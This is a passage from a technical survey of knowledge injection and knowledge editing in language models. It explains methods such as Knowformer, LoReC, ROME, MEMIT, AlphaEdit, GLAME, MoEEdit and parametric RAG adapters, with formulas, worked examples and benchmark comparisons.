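*The Graph Language* (Pirrò, 2026) reprints the Knowformer results for FLAN-T5-XXL and adds results for a newer method, GRALAN. GRALAN also encodes a graph as vectors, but puts them into the input and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. A trained classifier then picks the answer from the concepts in the graph. ARC contains school science questions, RiddleSense contains riddles, and all scores are percentages.

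| Method | OpenBookQA | RiddleSense | ARC | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XXL alone | 76.80 | 61.37 | 68.93 | 56.58 |
| LoRA, no graph | 88.60 | 74.90 | 78.54 | 65.61 |
| LoRA + GNP | 89.60 | 76.67 | 78.71 | 65.94 |
| LoRA + Knowformer | 90.00 | 80.98 | 79.78 | 90.08 |
| GRALAN | 89.87 | 81.03 | 80.56 | 89.65 |

Knowformer beats GNP by 7.5 points on average, but by only 1.9 points without PIQA. Among the other tests, only the 4.3-point lead on RiddleSense stands out, and the lead on OpenBookQA is two questions out of 500. The pattern is the same with the smaller FLAN-T5-XL (3 billion parameters), where Knowformer beats GNP by 0.9 to 2.9 points on three tests and by 22.7 points on PIQA.

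Training a LoRA adapter accounts for most of the improvement on the first three tests. It raises the OpenBookQA score by 11.8 points, and Knowformer adds another 1.4. The table also doesn't separate the effects of Knowformer's two main ideas, because GNP and Knowformer differ in both how edges are scored and where knowledge is injected.

Pirrò's experiments give some independent support to the scoring. Choosing graph relations by their similarity to those in the question, rather than taking a fixed-size neighbourhood, improved accuracy by 3% to 5% on complex questions. Following links four steps out from the question gave worse results than following them three steps.

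### The PIQA figure

In PIQA, a model must choose which of two methods would achieve a practical goal, such as whether to blow into a tin can or a trash bag to make an outdoor pillow. Random guessing would score 50%. It would be surprising if a graph of word associations helped more on PIQA than on other tasks, and judging by the numbers, it doesn't seem to have.

The baselines and Knowformer appear to have been tested on different PIQA questions. PIQA has 1,838 validation questions and 3,084 test questions, and a score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. All 22 PIQA scores that Tian and colleagues report fit a set of 919 questions, exactly half of the validation set. Their result for LoRA with GNP on FLAN-T5-XL, 64.31%, is 591 out of 919, and no whole number out of 3,084 gives that percentage. Knowformer's 90.08% is 2,778 out of 3,084, and it fits neither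 919 nor 1,838. This agrees with EchoDreamer's instructions, under which users upload their PIQA answers to a public leaderboard that scores the hidden test set.

However, using different questions should not change the score by 20 points. In *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the benchmark, RoBERTa scored 79.2% on the validation questions and 77.1% on the test questions.

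Tian and colleagues' baselines look wrong. They report 65.61% after fully fine-tuning a model with 11 billion parameters, but Bisk and colleagues got 77.1% by fine-tuning one with 355 million parameters and no graph. Even BERT scored 66.8%, although Bisk and colleagues had filtered out questions that it found easy.

Models of the T5 family normally do much better. In *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters and reached 80.2% on the validation questions without using a graph. Their 11-billion-parameter T5, trained on several tests of common sense and also without a graph, reached 90.1%. Knowformer's scores of about 87% and 90% are ordinary for T5 models of its size.

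Lourie and colleagues also added ConceptNet triples to the smaller model's training, and its PIQA score rose only from 80.2% to 80.5%. Training on triples is different from injecting them, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from Knowformer, but it makes a gain of more than 20 points from the same graph hard to believe.

Most likely, an unidentified problem in Tian and colleagues' setup held down their PIQA scores, and later papers copied those scores instead of rerunning the baselines. A fair test would score LoRA alone and LoRA with Knowformer on the same 3,084 questions.

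GRALAN's results support the same conclusion. It puts nothing into the feed-forward layers, yet it matches Knowformer on PIQA, with 89.65%, and on the other three tests. On this evidence, a well-chosen graph helps a little, and injecting it into feed-forward layers is no better than putting it into the input. GNP is also an unreliable baseline outside the FLAN-T5 family. *Question-Aware Knowledge Graph Prompting for Enhancing Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GNP sometimes did worse than the model alone on Llama 2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots.

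### Injecting only when the model is uncertain

Kformer and Knowformer inject entries for every question. *LoReC* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) injects them only when the model's prediction seems uncertain, without any new training. It runs on top of existing systems that classify graph nodes, for example by assigning each paper in a citation network to a field. These systems already put graph tokens, vectors that describe a node's neighbourhood, into the prompt next to the text.

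Zhan and colleagues found that the models made little use of the graph tokens. In deeper layers, over 90% of attention went to the text. On Citeseer, a citation network, the GraphPrompter system scored 66.52% with graph tokens, while the same language model, Qwen3-8B, scored 65.91% from text alone.

LoReC measures uncertainty at each layer. It turns the running vector into probabilities for the $N$ most likely next tokens and computes

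$$H = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i$$

$H$ is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when all candidates are equally likely. With two candidates, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47, while 0.75 and 0.25 give 0.81. LoReC intervenes above 0.75, using layers 8 to 16. In the published pseudocode, it injects at most once per generated token. It then calculates

$$\widehat{\mathrm{FFN}}(x) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{FFN}(x) + \alpha \sum_j f(x\cdot g_j)\, g_j$$

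where $g_j$ are the graph tokens. This differs from Kformer in two ways.

LoReC has no projectors, so each graph token serves as both key vector and value vector. An entry can therefore only reinforce whatever in $x$ already resembles the graph token, whereas an entry in Kformer can respond to one thing and add another, as recalling a fact requires. LoReC's entries work as reminders of the prompt and would be a poor way to supply a new fact, such as a country's capital.

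LoReC also scales down the layer's own output when it adds graph knowledge. In the same small layer, with $g = (1,-1)$, ReLU and $\alpha = 0.25$, the input (2, 1) gives 0.75 × (1, 3) + 0.25 × (1, −1) = (1, 2). For the input (1, 2), the graph token is inactive, but the output shrinks from (−6, 6) to (−4.5, 4.5). With Kformer's additive formula, an inactive entry would have left the output unchanged. This shrinkage may help explain why Zhan and colleagues found that an $\alpha$ of about 25% worked best and that values above 35% did harm.

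Computing the graph term separately is useful in models with gated layers, such as Llama 2 and Qwen3. An extra neuron in these layers would need two input vectors, which LoReC avoids because its graph term doesn't pass through the gate.

LoReC's reported accuracy gains reach 2.58 points with GraphGPT as the base system and 5.12 points with GraphPrompter. The larger gain was on Citeseer, where accuracy rose from 66.52% to 71.64%. On Cora, another citation network, GraphPrompter's accuracy stayed at 80.26%. LoReC combines three interventions. It injects graph tokens, increases the attention they receive, and corrects the final scores by comparing them with those from a text-only run and from an altered graph. Zhan and colleagues found that each part helped on its own, so the reported gains can't be attributed to the feed-forward layer alone.

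The full method raised the time per generated token on Citeseer from 45 to 83 milliseconds, and memory use from 18.4 to 27.9 gigabytes. The extra runs for the final correction probably account for much of the increase.

Using uncertainty as the trigger limits how well LoReC could correct outdated knowledge. A model that assigns high probability to last year's office-holder would have a low $H$, so the correction would not be triggered.

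### What stays in the model

The facts are temporary in all three methods. To change what the model receives, an operator edits the search index or the graph, and the next question uses the new version. Deleting an item there is also straightforward, though the model may still know the same fact from pretraining. (A graph can guide lasting changes too: the editing method GLAME uses one to calculate new weights.)

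The trained parts that deliver the facts stay in the model after the entries are removed, except in LoReC, which adds no trained parts to the systems it runs on. Kformer keeps its projectors, its embedding table for retrieved text, and any changes that fine-tuning made to RoBERTa. With RoBERTa-base's 768-dimensional vectors, the projectors for three layers alone contain about 3.5 million weights. Knowformer keeps its graph network and projectors. In the results above, it also keeps a LoRA adapter and is trained separately for each test. Removing the entries therefore restores the original computation only if the rest of the model never changed and no adapter remains.

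None of the three papers measures these lasting effects. Kformer and Knowformer report scores on multiple-choice tests for which they trained the model, and LoReC reports scores on choosing among a fixed set of categories. These scores don't show whether a model trained with Kformer or Knowformer gets worse at arithmetic, at writing, or at answering questions when the injection is switched off. Zhang and colleagues published t-SNE plots, which are two-dimensional maps of the injected vectors, but these can't reveal such damage.

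The tests also provide little evidence about what happens when retrieved text contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. They mostly cover common sense or textbook knowledge, where the retrieved material agrees with pretraining or fills a gap. Nobody injected a sentence stating that an office had changed hands and then checked whether the model answered with the new name, or added a false sentence to the index to see how easily it would mislead the model. Yao and colleagues showed that too many irrelevant sentences lower accuracy, but a single false sentence that is relevant could do more harm, because its key vector would match the question as well as that of a true sentence.

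## Rewriting existing weights with a closed formula

Unlike temporary entries, knowledge edits leave the new fact in the weights. The best-known editing methods calculate a change to $W_{\text{down}}$ from a formula instead of training the model.

Every input uses this matrix, so an edit can affect other facts, and the methods differ mainly in how they limit that effect. ROME makes the matrix produce exactly the required output for the new fact while changing its outputs for ordinary text as little as possible. MEMIT writes thousands of facts at once and allows some error in each. AlphaEdit changes the matrix only in directions that barely affect a chosen set of other facts.

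### The ROME update

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps.

1. Find the activation key. The model generates 50 random texts of 2 to 10 tokens, and the editor adds "Space Needle" to the end of each. The average of the neuron activations at the last token of the name is the key $k$.
2. Find the wanted output. Gradient descent searches for a vector $v_{\text{new}}$ which, in place of the layer's normal output at that token, makes the model continue "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were. No weights change in this step.
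3. Solve for a new $W_{\text{down}}$ that turns $k$ into $v_{\text{new}}$.

The calculation also works in gated layers, because it takes the activations as given and doesn't depend on how the layer produced them.

The key is computed from text that ends with the subject, so the key contains nothing about the relation. The new output therefore appears whenever the model processes the name "Space Needle", including in a question about the tower's height. Only the penalty in step 2 protects the model's other knowledge about the subject, and it covers a single prompt.

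Step 3 is a least-squares problem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, write it in a convenient form. Let $W$ be the old matrix, $\Delta W$ the change, $v_{\text{old}} = Wk$ the old output, and $q$ an activation key from ordinary text. The editor wants

$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \mathbb{E}_q\,\|\Delta W\, q\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad (W + \Delta W)\,k = v_{\text{new}}$$

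The average disturbance depends on ordinary text only through the matrix

$$C = \mathbb{E}_q\,[\,q q^\top]$$

The entry $C_{ij}$ is the average product of the activations of neurons $i$ and $j$, so each diagonal entry is a neuron's average squared activation.

Each row of $\Delta W$ affects one output number, so the rows can be solved separately. Call a row $\delta$ and the change it must produce $r_i$, which is entry $i$ of $v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}}$. The task is to minimise $\delta C \delta^\top$ subject to $\delta k = r_i$. At the minimum, the gradient of the disturbance must be proportional to the gradient of the constraint, so $\delta C = \mu k^\top$ for some number $\mu$, and hence $\delta = \mu k^\top C^{-1}$. Putting this into the constraint gives $\mu = r_i / (k^\top C^{-1} k)$. Stacking the rows gives the ROME update:

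$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

Meng and colleagues derived the same formula by assuming that pretraining had already made $W$ the best least-squares fit to a set of stored keys and values. This assumption is doubtful because pretraining optimises text prediction, and the derivation above doesn't need it. They also defined $C$ as a sum instead of an average, but this makes no difference because the scale of $C$ cancels.

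The formula also gives the side effects. For any other key $q$, the output changes by

$$\Delta W\, q = (v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})\,\frac{k^\top C^{-1} q}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

The edit changes the output for every input in the same direction, multiplied by a number that depends on how much the input's key overlaps with the edited key $k$. This number is 1 for $k$ itself and 0 for a key with no overlap. It can also be negative, which pushes the output the opposite way.

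### A worked edit

Take a layer with two neurons and two outputs, where

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad k = (1,1), \qquad v_{\text{new}} = (3,2)$$

The old output for $k$ is (1, 2), so the required change is (2, 0).

Suppose first that both neurons are equally active in ordinary text and that their activations are uncorrelated, so that $C$ is the identity matrix. Then $C^{-1}k = (1,1)$ and $k^\top C^{-1}k = 2$, which gives

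$$\Delta W = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

The key (1, 1) now produces (3, 2). The key (1, −1) has no overlap with (1, 1) and still produces (1, −2). But the output for (1, 0) moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0), which is half the change for (1, 1).

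Now suppose that the first neuron's average squared activation is 4 and the second's is 1, so $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. Then $C^{-1}k = (0.25, 1)$ and $k^\top C^{-1}k = 1.25$. The new matrix is

$$W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1.4 & 1.6\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

The edit still succeeds exactly, but the output for (1, 0) moves only to (1.4, 0). ROME has shifted most of the change to the second neuron, which ordinary text uses less. As a result, outputs for inputs that do use the second neuron can change more. The output for (0, 1) moves from (0, 2) to (1.6, 2), compared with (1, 2) in the first version. The output for (1, −1), which the first version did not change, is now (−0.2, −2). Measured with the second $C$, the average squared disturbance is 3.2, compared with 5 for the first version of the edit.

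ROME guarantees the layer's output for one averaged key. Among all the matrices that produce this output, it chooses the one that disturbs the layer's other outputs least on average. The output for a rare fact can still change a lot, because rare facts count for little in the average.

### What the average costs, and how well edits work

Before the first edit, the editor has to estimate $C$ by running ordinary text through the model. According to *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the standard procedure uses about 44 million tokens for each edited layer. For GPT-J, this took 36 hours on one GPU.

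Gupta and colleagues found that most of this work is unnecessary. $C$ has an inverse only if the sample contains at least as many independent keys as the layer has neurons, which is 16,384 for GPT-J. Sampling twice that many keys gave nearly the same editing scores as using the full 44 million. Llama 2 7B needed about ten times its minimum, probably because many of its keys were similar. They didn't test long sequences of edits or the model's other abilities, where a poor estimate of $C$ might do more harm.

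Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false facts, and restored the model after each edit. An edit counted as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, which is easier than making it the top prediction. To measure side effects, they asked the model about similar subjects for which the old answer was still right. For example, after changing Pierre Curie's field to medicine, they checked whether the model also gave medicine as another physicist's field. All scores below are percentages.

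| Model and method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

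Fine-tuning also changed $W_{\text{down}}$ in one layer and made the edited fact as likely as ROME did, but the model then gave the new answer for many similar subjects too. ROME mostly avoided this. Dai and colleagues' knowledge-neuron method hardly changed the answers at all.

Measuring side effects on similar subjects matters because random facts can hide them. On zsRE, an older test, Meng and colleagues used randomly chosen facts, and nearly every method looked harmless. This test is too easy because, in the formula, a random fact's key probably overlaps little with the edited fact's key, while another physicist's key may overlap with it a lot.

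Fifteen volunteers also compared texts written by edited models. They were 1.8 times more likely to find ROME's text consistent with the new fact than text from a more constrained form of fine-tuning, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, a difference the automatic fluency score did not detect.

### Writing thousands of facts with MEMIT

ROME adds one fact at a time, and a layer generally can't meet more exact constraints than it has neurons. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore replaced the exact constraint with a compromise. Their method, MEMIT, minimises the total error on the new facts plus the disturbance to ordinary text:

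$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \sum_{i=1}^{u}\|(W+\Delta W)k_i - v_i\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q\|\Delta W\,q\|^2$$

Here $u$ is the number of new facts, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method protects old outputs. Put the new keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K_1$, and the required changes $v_i - Wk_i$ as the columns of $R$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(\Delta W K_1 - R)K_1^\top + \lambda\,\Delta W\, C = 0$, and therefore

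$$\Delta W = R K_1^\top\left(\lambda C + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

For a single fact, the MEMIT update is the ROME update multiplied by $a/(1+a)$, where $a = k^\top C^{-1}k/\lambda$. With the second $C$ from the worked example and $\lambda = 1$, $a$ is 1.25, so MEMIT makes 56% of the requested change. The output for (1, 1) becomes (2.11, 2) instead of (3, 2), and the output for (1, 0) moves only to (1.22, 0).

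In real models the shortfall can be just as large. The average of $q^\top C^{-1}q$ over ordinary keys always equals the number of neurons. Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical $\lambda$, so in GPT-J a key with this average value has $a \approx 1.09$ and gets 52% of the change. Keys in rarer directions get a larger share.

MEMIT partly makes up for this by spreading the edit over several layers, which also keeps the change to any one matrix smaller. For GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8. The editor first finds a vector that would express the new fact if it replaced the running vector after layer 8. It then makes an edit to layer 3 that is meant to close one-sixth of the gap between the two vectors, an edit to layer 4 meant to close one-fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8, where the edit is meant to close all of it. After each edit, the editor recalculates the activations, because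 changing one layer alters the keys in the next. If an early edit closes less of the gap than intended, the later edits are calculated to make up the difference.

MEMIT requires that a batch contain no contradictory requests, such as two different sports for Michael Jordan. But compatible requests can also conflict, because MEMIT's keys, like ROME's, depend only on the subject. If a batch changes both Jordan's sport and his birthplace, the two facts have practically the same key but different target outputs. Least squares then pulls the output for that key toward the average of the two targets, so neither fact gets its own. CounterFact rarely exposes this problem because its 21,919 records cover 20,391 subjects. The problem would matter more when loading a knowledge graph, where one entity often has dozens of facts.

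After MEMIT wrote 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 98.9% of the edited prompts and 88.6% of the paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5% before the edits. MEMIT did slightly worse on all three measures with GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on each measure, no better than chance. But at ten or fewer edits, ROME generalised better to paraphrases, which Meng and colleagues attribute to its exact constraint.

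The 10,000 edits took 7.4 hours, partly because the code searched for the target outputs one after another. MEMIT is still a common choice. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), for example, uses it to represent this kind of method.

### AlphaEdit's projection

In the worked example, raising the first neuron's entry in $C$ from 1 to 4 reduced the disturbance to the key (1, 0) from 1 to 0.4. As the entry grows further, the disturbance approaches zero and ROME puts almost all of the change on the second neuron. AlphaEdit imposes this limit directly, requiring zero disturbance for a set of keys that the editor wants to preserve.

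Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, start with the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, arranged as the columns of a matrix $K_0$. They split $K_0K_0^\top$ into its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues, which measure how much the preserved keys use each direction. From the directions with eigenvalues near zero, collected as the columns of $\hat U$, they build a projection matrix

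$$P = \hat U \hat U^\top$$

Multiplying a change by $P$ removes everything outside those directions. If the preserved keys make no use of them at all, then $PK_0 = 0$ and

$$(W + \Delta W P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The layer's outputs for the preserved keys stay exactly as they were, whatever $\Delta W$ is. The editor can then drop the term for ordinary text and solve for the new facts alone, with a small penalty on the size of the change. If $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, the result is

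$$\Delta W_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^\top P\left(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\right)^{-1}$$

Suppose the layer in the example should preserve its output for (1, 0). The only unused direction is then (0, 1), so $P$ keeps the second column of any weight change and sets the first to zero. The table compares the outputs under each method.

| Method | (1, 1), target (3, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
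| No edit | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| ROME, neurons equally active | (3, 2) | (2, 0) | (1, 2) |
| ROME, first neuron more active | (3, 2) | (1.4, 0) | (1.6, 2) |
| MEMIT, first neuron more active, $\lambda = 1$ | (2.11, 2) | (1.22, 0) | (0.89, 2) |
| AlphaEdit, preserving (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |

AlphaEdit leaves (1, 0) alone but gets only halfway to the target, because the formula also penalises large changes. A first edit with a single fact makes a fraction $k^\top Pk/(1 + k^\top Pk)$ of the requested change. This is almost all of the change if the key has a large component in the unused directions, and none of it if the key lies entirely in directions that the preserved facts use.

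The guarantee for preserved facts is also weaker in practice than in the proof. In a layer with 16,384 neurons, 100,000 keys will normally have at least a small component in every direction, so no direction has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Fang and colleagues treat every eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero, so the edit can still change preserved outputs slightly. The projection protects a fact outside the sample only if its key resembles those in the sample. It does not protect earlier edits. The term with $K_p$ penalizes disturbing them but does not prevent it.

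Even so, the projection helps. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit had a 98.9% success rate on the edited prompts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. However, Liu and colleagues measured only 66.3% for AlphaEdit over a stream of more than 20,000 single edits.

### Using a graph to choose the new output

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit take a list of separate facts. If LeBron James moves from the Miami Heat to the Los Angeles Lakers, he also works in a different city, but the edit request includes only the new team. In *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) introduce GLAME, which tries to include such consequences in a single edit. GLAME changes how the editor finds $v_{\text{new}}$ and leaves the rest of ROME as it is.

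GLAME looks up the new object, here the Lakers, in an external knowledge graph and samples some of its neighbours, such as Los Angeles. It can then sample their neighbours too. Together with the edited fact, these links form a small graph that connects LeBron James through the Lakers to facts that may now apply to him. Each entity and relation starts with a vector from an early layer of the language model.

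At each step, a graph neural network then updates the vector $z_s$ of an entity $s$ from its neighbours $o$ and the relations $r$ that connect them:

$$z_s' = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_{o} A\,(z_o + z_r) + B\,z_s\right)$$

$A$ and $B$ are matrices that the editor trains. The network has as many steps as the graph has links from the subject to its farthest entity, so information from the whole graph can reach the subject. GLAME adds the subject's final vector to the layer's old output:

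$$v_{\text{new}} = v_{\text{old}} + z_s$$

For each edit, GLAME trains the graph network until this output makes the model predict the new object. As in ROME, a penalty keeps the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" close to the original ones. GLAME then writes $v_{\text{new}}$ into $W_{\text{down}}$ with the ROME formula.

The training objective contains only the edited fact, so it rewards the model for answering "Lakers" but not for answering "Los Angeles" when asked where James works. Such consequences can get into the weights only because the graph network builds its output from vectors that describe them. An ordinary ROME edit has the same objective but doesn't use these vectors.

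Zhang and colleagues tested GLAME on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using CounterFactPlus and MQuAKE, two sets of questions that require reasoning from an edited fact. They report that GLAME significantly improves on earlier methods in using the new facts. They also compared it with writing the longer chains of relations directly into the model with ROME or MEMIT. That approach needs several changes to the weights, which they warn can disrupt the original edit, while GLAME makes a single rank-one change however large the graph is.

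The method requires a correct, up-to-date graph. It also starts from the new object, so it finds facts that follow from James joining the Lakers but misses facts about him that depended on his playing for the Heat.

### Models with many experts

The formulas so far assume one $W_{\text{down}}$ per layer. In models that split the layer into experts, known as mixture-of-experts models, there are many. A small component called a router gives each expert a score for the current token, picks the highest-scoring few, and turns their scores into weights $g_n$ that add up to one. The layer's output is

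$$v = \sum_n g_n W_n k_n$$

where $W_n$ is expert $n$'s own $W_{\text{down}}$ and $k_n$ its own activation key. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer and uses 8 per token. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, describe three complications for editing.

One difficulty is that the layer combines the outputs of several active experts. Suppose a token uses expert A with weight 0.75 and expert B with weight 0.25. If an editor changes only B, B's output must change by four times the required amount, and the edit will have a much larger effect on text that relies more on B. If the two keys have the same length, the smallest total change assigns 90% of the correction to A and 10% to B.

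Calculating that division for all experts together is slow, because the least-squares problem then includes every neuron of every expert, and the time to solve it directly grows with the cube of the number of neurons. With 128 experts, this takes about 2 million times as much work as with one.

The third complication does not arise in ordinary models. An edit changes the running vector that later routers take as input, so they may send tokens to different experts. An edit that barely disturbs its own layer could therefore have larger effects in later layers.

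MoEEdit deals with the first two by updating one expert at a time. It holds the other experts fixed, solves a small least-squares problem for the remaining error, and cycles through the experts repeatedly. Between 6 and 10 rounds were usually enough. To keep routing stable, it gives each expert its own AlphaEdit projection, which keeps the layer's output for preserved keys, and therefore the input to later routers, nearly the same.

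Gu and colleagues tested MoEEdit on 1,000 CounterFact edits, made in batches of 50. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it succeeded on 99.3% of the edited prompts and 94.1% of the paraphrases, and the score for similar subjects fell only from 84.5% to 81.0%. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it succeeded on 95.9% of the edited prompts but only 44.1% of the paraphrases, compared with 58.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

The projection did stabilise routing. Gu and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of experts chosen both before and after the edits by the number chosen at either time. The result was about 88% for MoEEdit, meaning that roughly one expert was replaced for every two tokens. It was about 73% without the projection and between 24% and 31% for fine-tuning. The figures were almost identical for prompts about edited facts and prompts about other facts.

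Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, return to a closed formula. They use an algebraic identity that replaces the huge matrix inversion with one whose size depends only on the number of facts in the batch:

$$\Psi^\top(\Psi\Psi^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} = (\Psi^\top\Psi + \lambda I)^{-1}\Psi^\top$$

Each column of $\Psi$ holds one fact's keys for all experts, multiplied by the router's weights. For a batch of 50 facts, the matrix to invert on the right is only 50 by 50, however many experts there are.

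A direct version of this, which solves the problem once and spreads the result over several layers, was fast but generalised poorly. The full method, MoTE, therefore also restricts the change to patterns shared by the experts' existing weights. Once the target outputs were known, MoTE wrote 1,000 facts into Qwen3-30B-A3B in 77 seconds, compared with 477 for MoEEdit. It was less accurate than MoEEdit, especially on the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where it succeeded on 68.4% of paraphrases and MoEEdit on 78.6%.

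Small differences between these methods' scores may not mean much. When Maksimov and colleagues ran MoEEdit on Qwen3-30B-A3B, it succeeded on 86.5% of the paraphrases, 7.6 points lower than Gu and colleagues had reported. That gap is larger than MoEEdit's 3.9-point lead over MoTE in the same test. Maksimov and colleagues list a version of the model labelled 2507, which may explain part of the difference between the two MoEEdit results.

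## Training knowledge into adapters, selected weights and added neurons

ROME and its successors need each fact as a subject, a prompt and a new answer. Manuals, contracts and news reports don't come in that form, but training can use them as they are or after a model has rewritten them. Training is less predictable, though, because gradient descent has no equivalent of the ROME formula, which gives the change to a layer's other outputs in advance.

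Training can update an adapter added beside the original weights, some of the original weights, new neurons, or entries in a special memory layer. The form of the training examples seems to matter at least as much as this choice. If the examples supply a document along with questions about it, training puts little pressure on the weights to store the document's contents.

### One adapter per document

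Retrieval into the prompt, also known as retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, makes a model reread the same passages for every question. Su, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, kept the retrieval step but replaced the pasted text with adapters. Their system takes four steps:

1. Rewrite: the model rewrites a document once and writes three questions about it, with answers.
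2. Train: each training example joins a version of the document, a question and its answer. The model goes through the examples once, learning to predict every token, while only a rank-2 adapter on the feed-forward matrices changes.
3. Retrieve: when a user asks a question, a keyword search finds the three most relevant documents.
4. Merge: the system adds the three adapters to the weights and answers without the text.

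The first step responds to earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that a model can memorise a document and still fail questions about it. Rewrites and questions show the same facts in other forms. (Synthetic document fine-tuning takes this idea much further, with many generated documents for one claim.)

With a scaling factor $\alpha$, the merged weights are

$$W' = W + \alpha\,(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_3A_3)$$

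Su and colleagues train each adapter separately, so its training doesn't account for the effects of the others. Suppose one document's adapter adds (4, 0) to neuron 1's value vector in the two-neuron layer used earlier. This correctly changes the output for (2, 1) from (1, 3) to (5, 3). If a second document's adapter also adds (0, −2) to that vector, the output becomes (5, 1), and the first document's fact may be lost.

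Adapters also take up far more space than text. Su and colleagues calculate 4.72 megabytes per document for Llama 3 8B, or 4.7 terabytes for a million documents. They count two feed-forward matrices per layer, but Llama 3 has three, so adapting all of them would take about 7.1 megabytes per document. Preparing an adapter takes about as much computation as processing 12 times the document's length. Each question then takes less computation because the model doesn't have to read the retrieved documents. With six documents retrieved per question, as in the paper's example, the savings equal the computation used for preparation after two questions for every document in the collection. With three, as in the experiments, this takes four questions per document. Since most documents in a large collection get few questions or none, Su and colleagues suggest making adapters only for the popular ones.

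### Adapters compared with the text itself

Su and colleagues scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Adapters usually scored higher than pasted text. With Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from several passages, pasted text scored 0.228, adapters 0.356, and both together 0.456.

*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Ni et al., 2025) showed that F1 favours the adapters because they produce short answers. Asked what a singer had fractured in an accident, the model with the article in its prompt answered "her nose, as she fractured it and lost some teeth", which scored 0.33. With the adapter it answered "her nose", which scored 1.0. Tang and colleagues therefore had another language model judge whether each answer was correct, and its judgements matched human ones in 96.7%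 of 300 cases.

They also wrote a harder test. The older tests draw on Wikipedia, which the models had probably seen in pretraining. The new one has 600 questions about 300 news articles from 2025, published after the models' training cutoff. Here the system always received the right passages, so retrieval errors did not affect the results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B.

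| Method | Average of four older tests | News from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 27.9 | 15.8 |
| Text in the prompt | 31.3 | 69.8 |
| Adapters | 33.3 | 20.3 |
| Text and adapters | 34.4 | 77.2 |

On the older tests, the adapters did slightly better than text in the prompt with this model and worse with two smaller ones. On the news, text in the prompt raised the score by 54 points, while the adapters raised it by only 4.5, about 8% of that gain. For the two smaller models, the shares were 4% and 9%.

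Tang and colleagues conclude that the adapters encode a document's general meaning but lose its details. Adapters for two passages from the same article were only slightly more alike than adapters for unrelated passages. The way the adapters are trained may also explain the lost details. Each training example puts the document before the question, so the model can learn to answer by reading the document. Only predicting the document's own words pushes its contents into the weights, and one pass over a few examples provides very little of that training.

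The same examples may explain why adapters help when the text is also present, because they train the model to read a passage and give a short answer. Tang and colleagues tested this with one general adapter, trained on 400 examples from the whole collection. On 2WikiMultihopQA, another test that requires combining passages, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 28.3% of questions correctly from the text alone, 40.0% with document adapters and 47.3% with the general adapter. The larger Qwen2.5-7B rose from 57.0% to 64.0% with document adapters but fell to 54.3% with the general one. Practice at answering explains part of the benefit, but something specific to the documents seems to contribute too.

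### Producing the adapter in one pass

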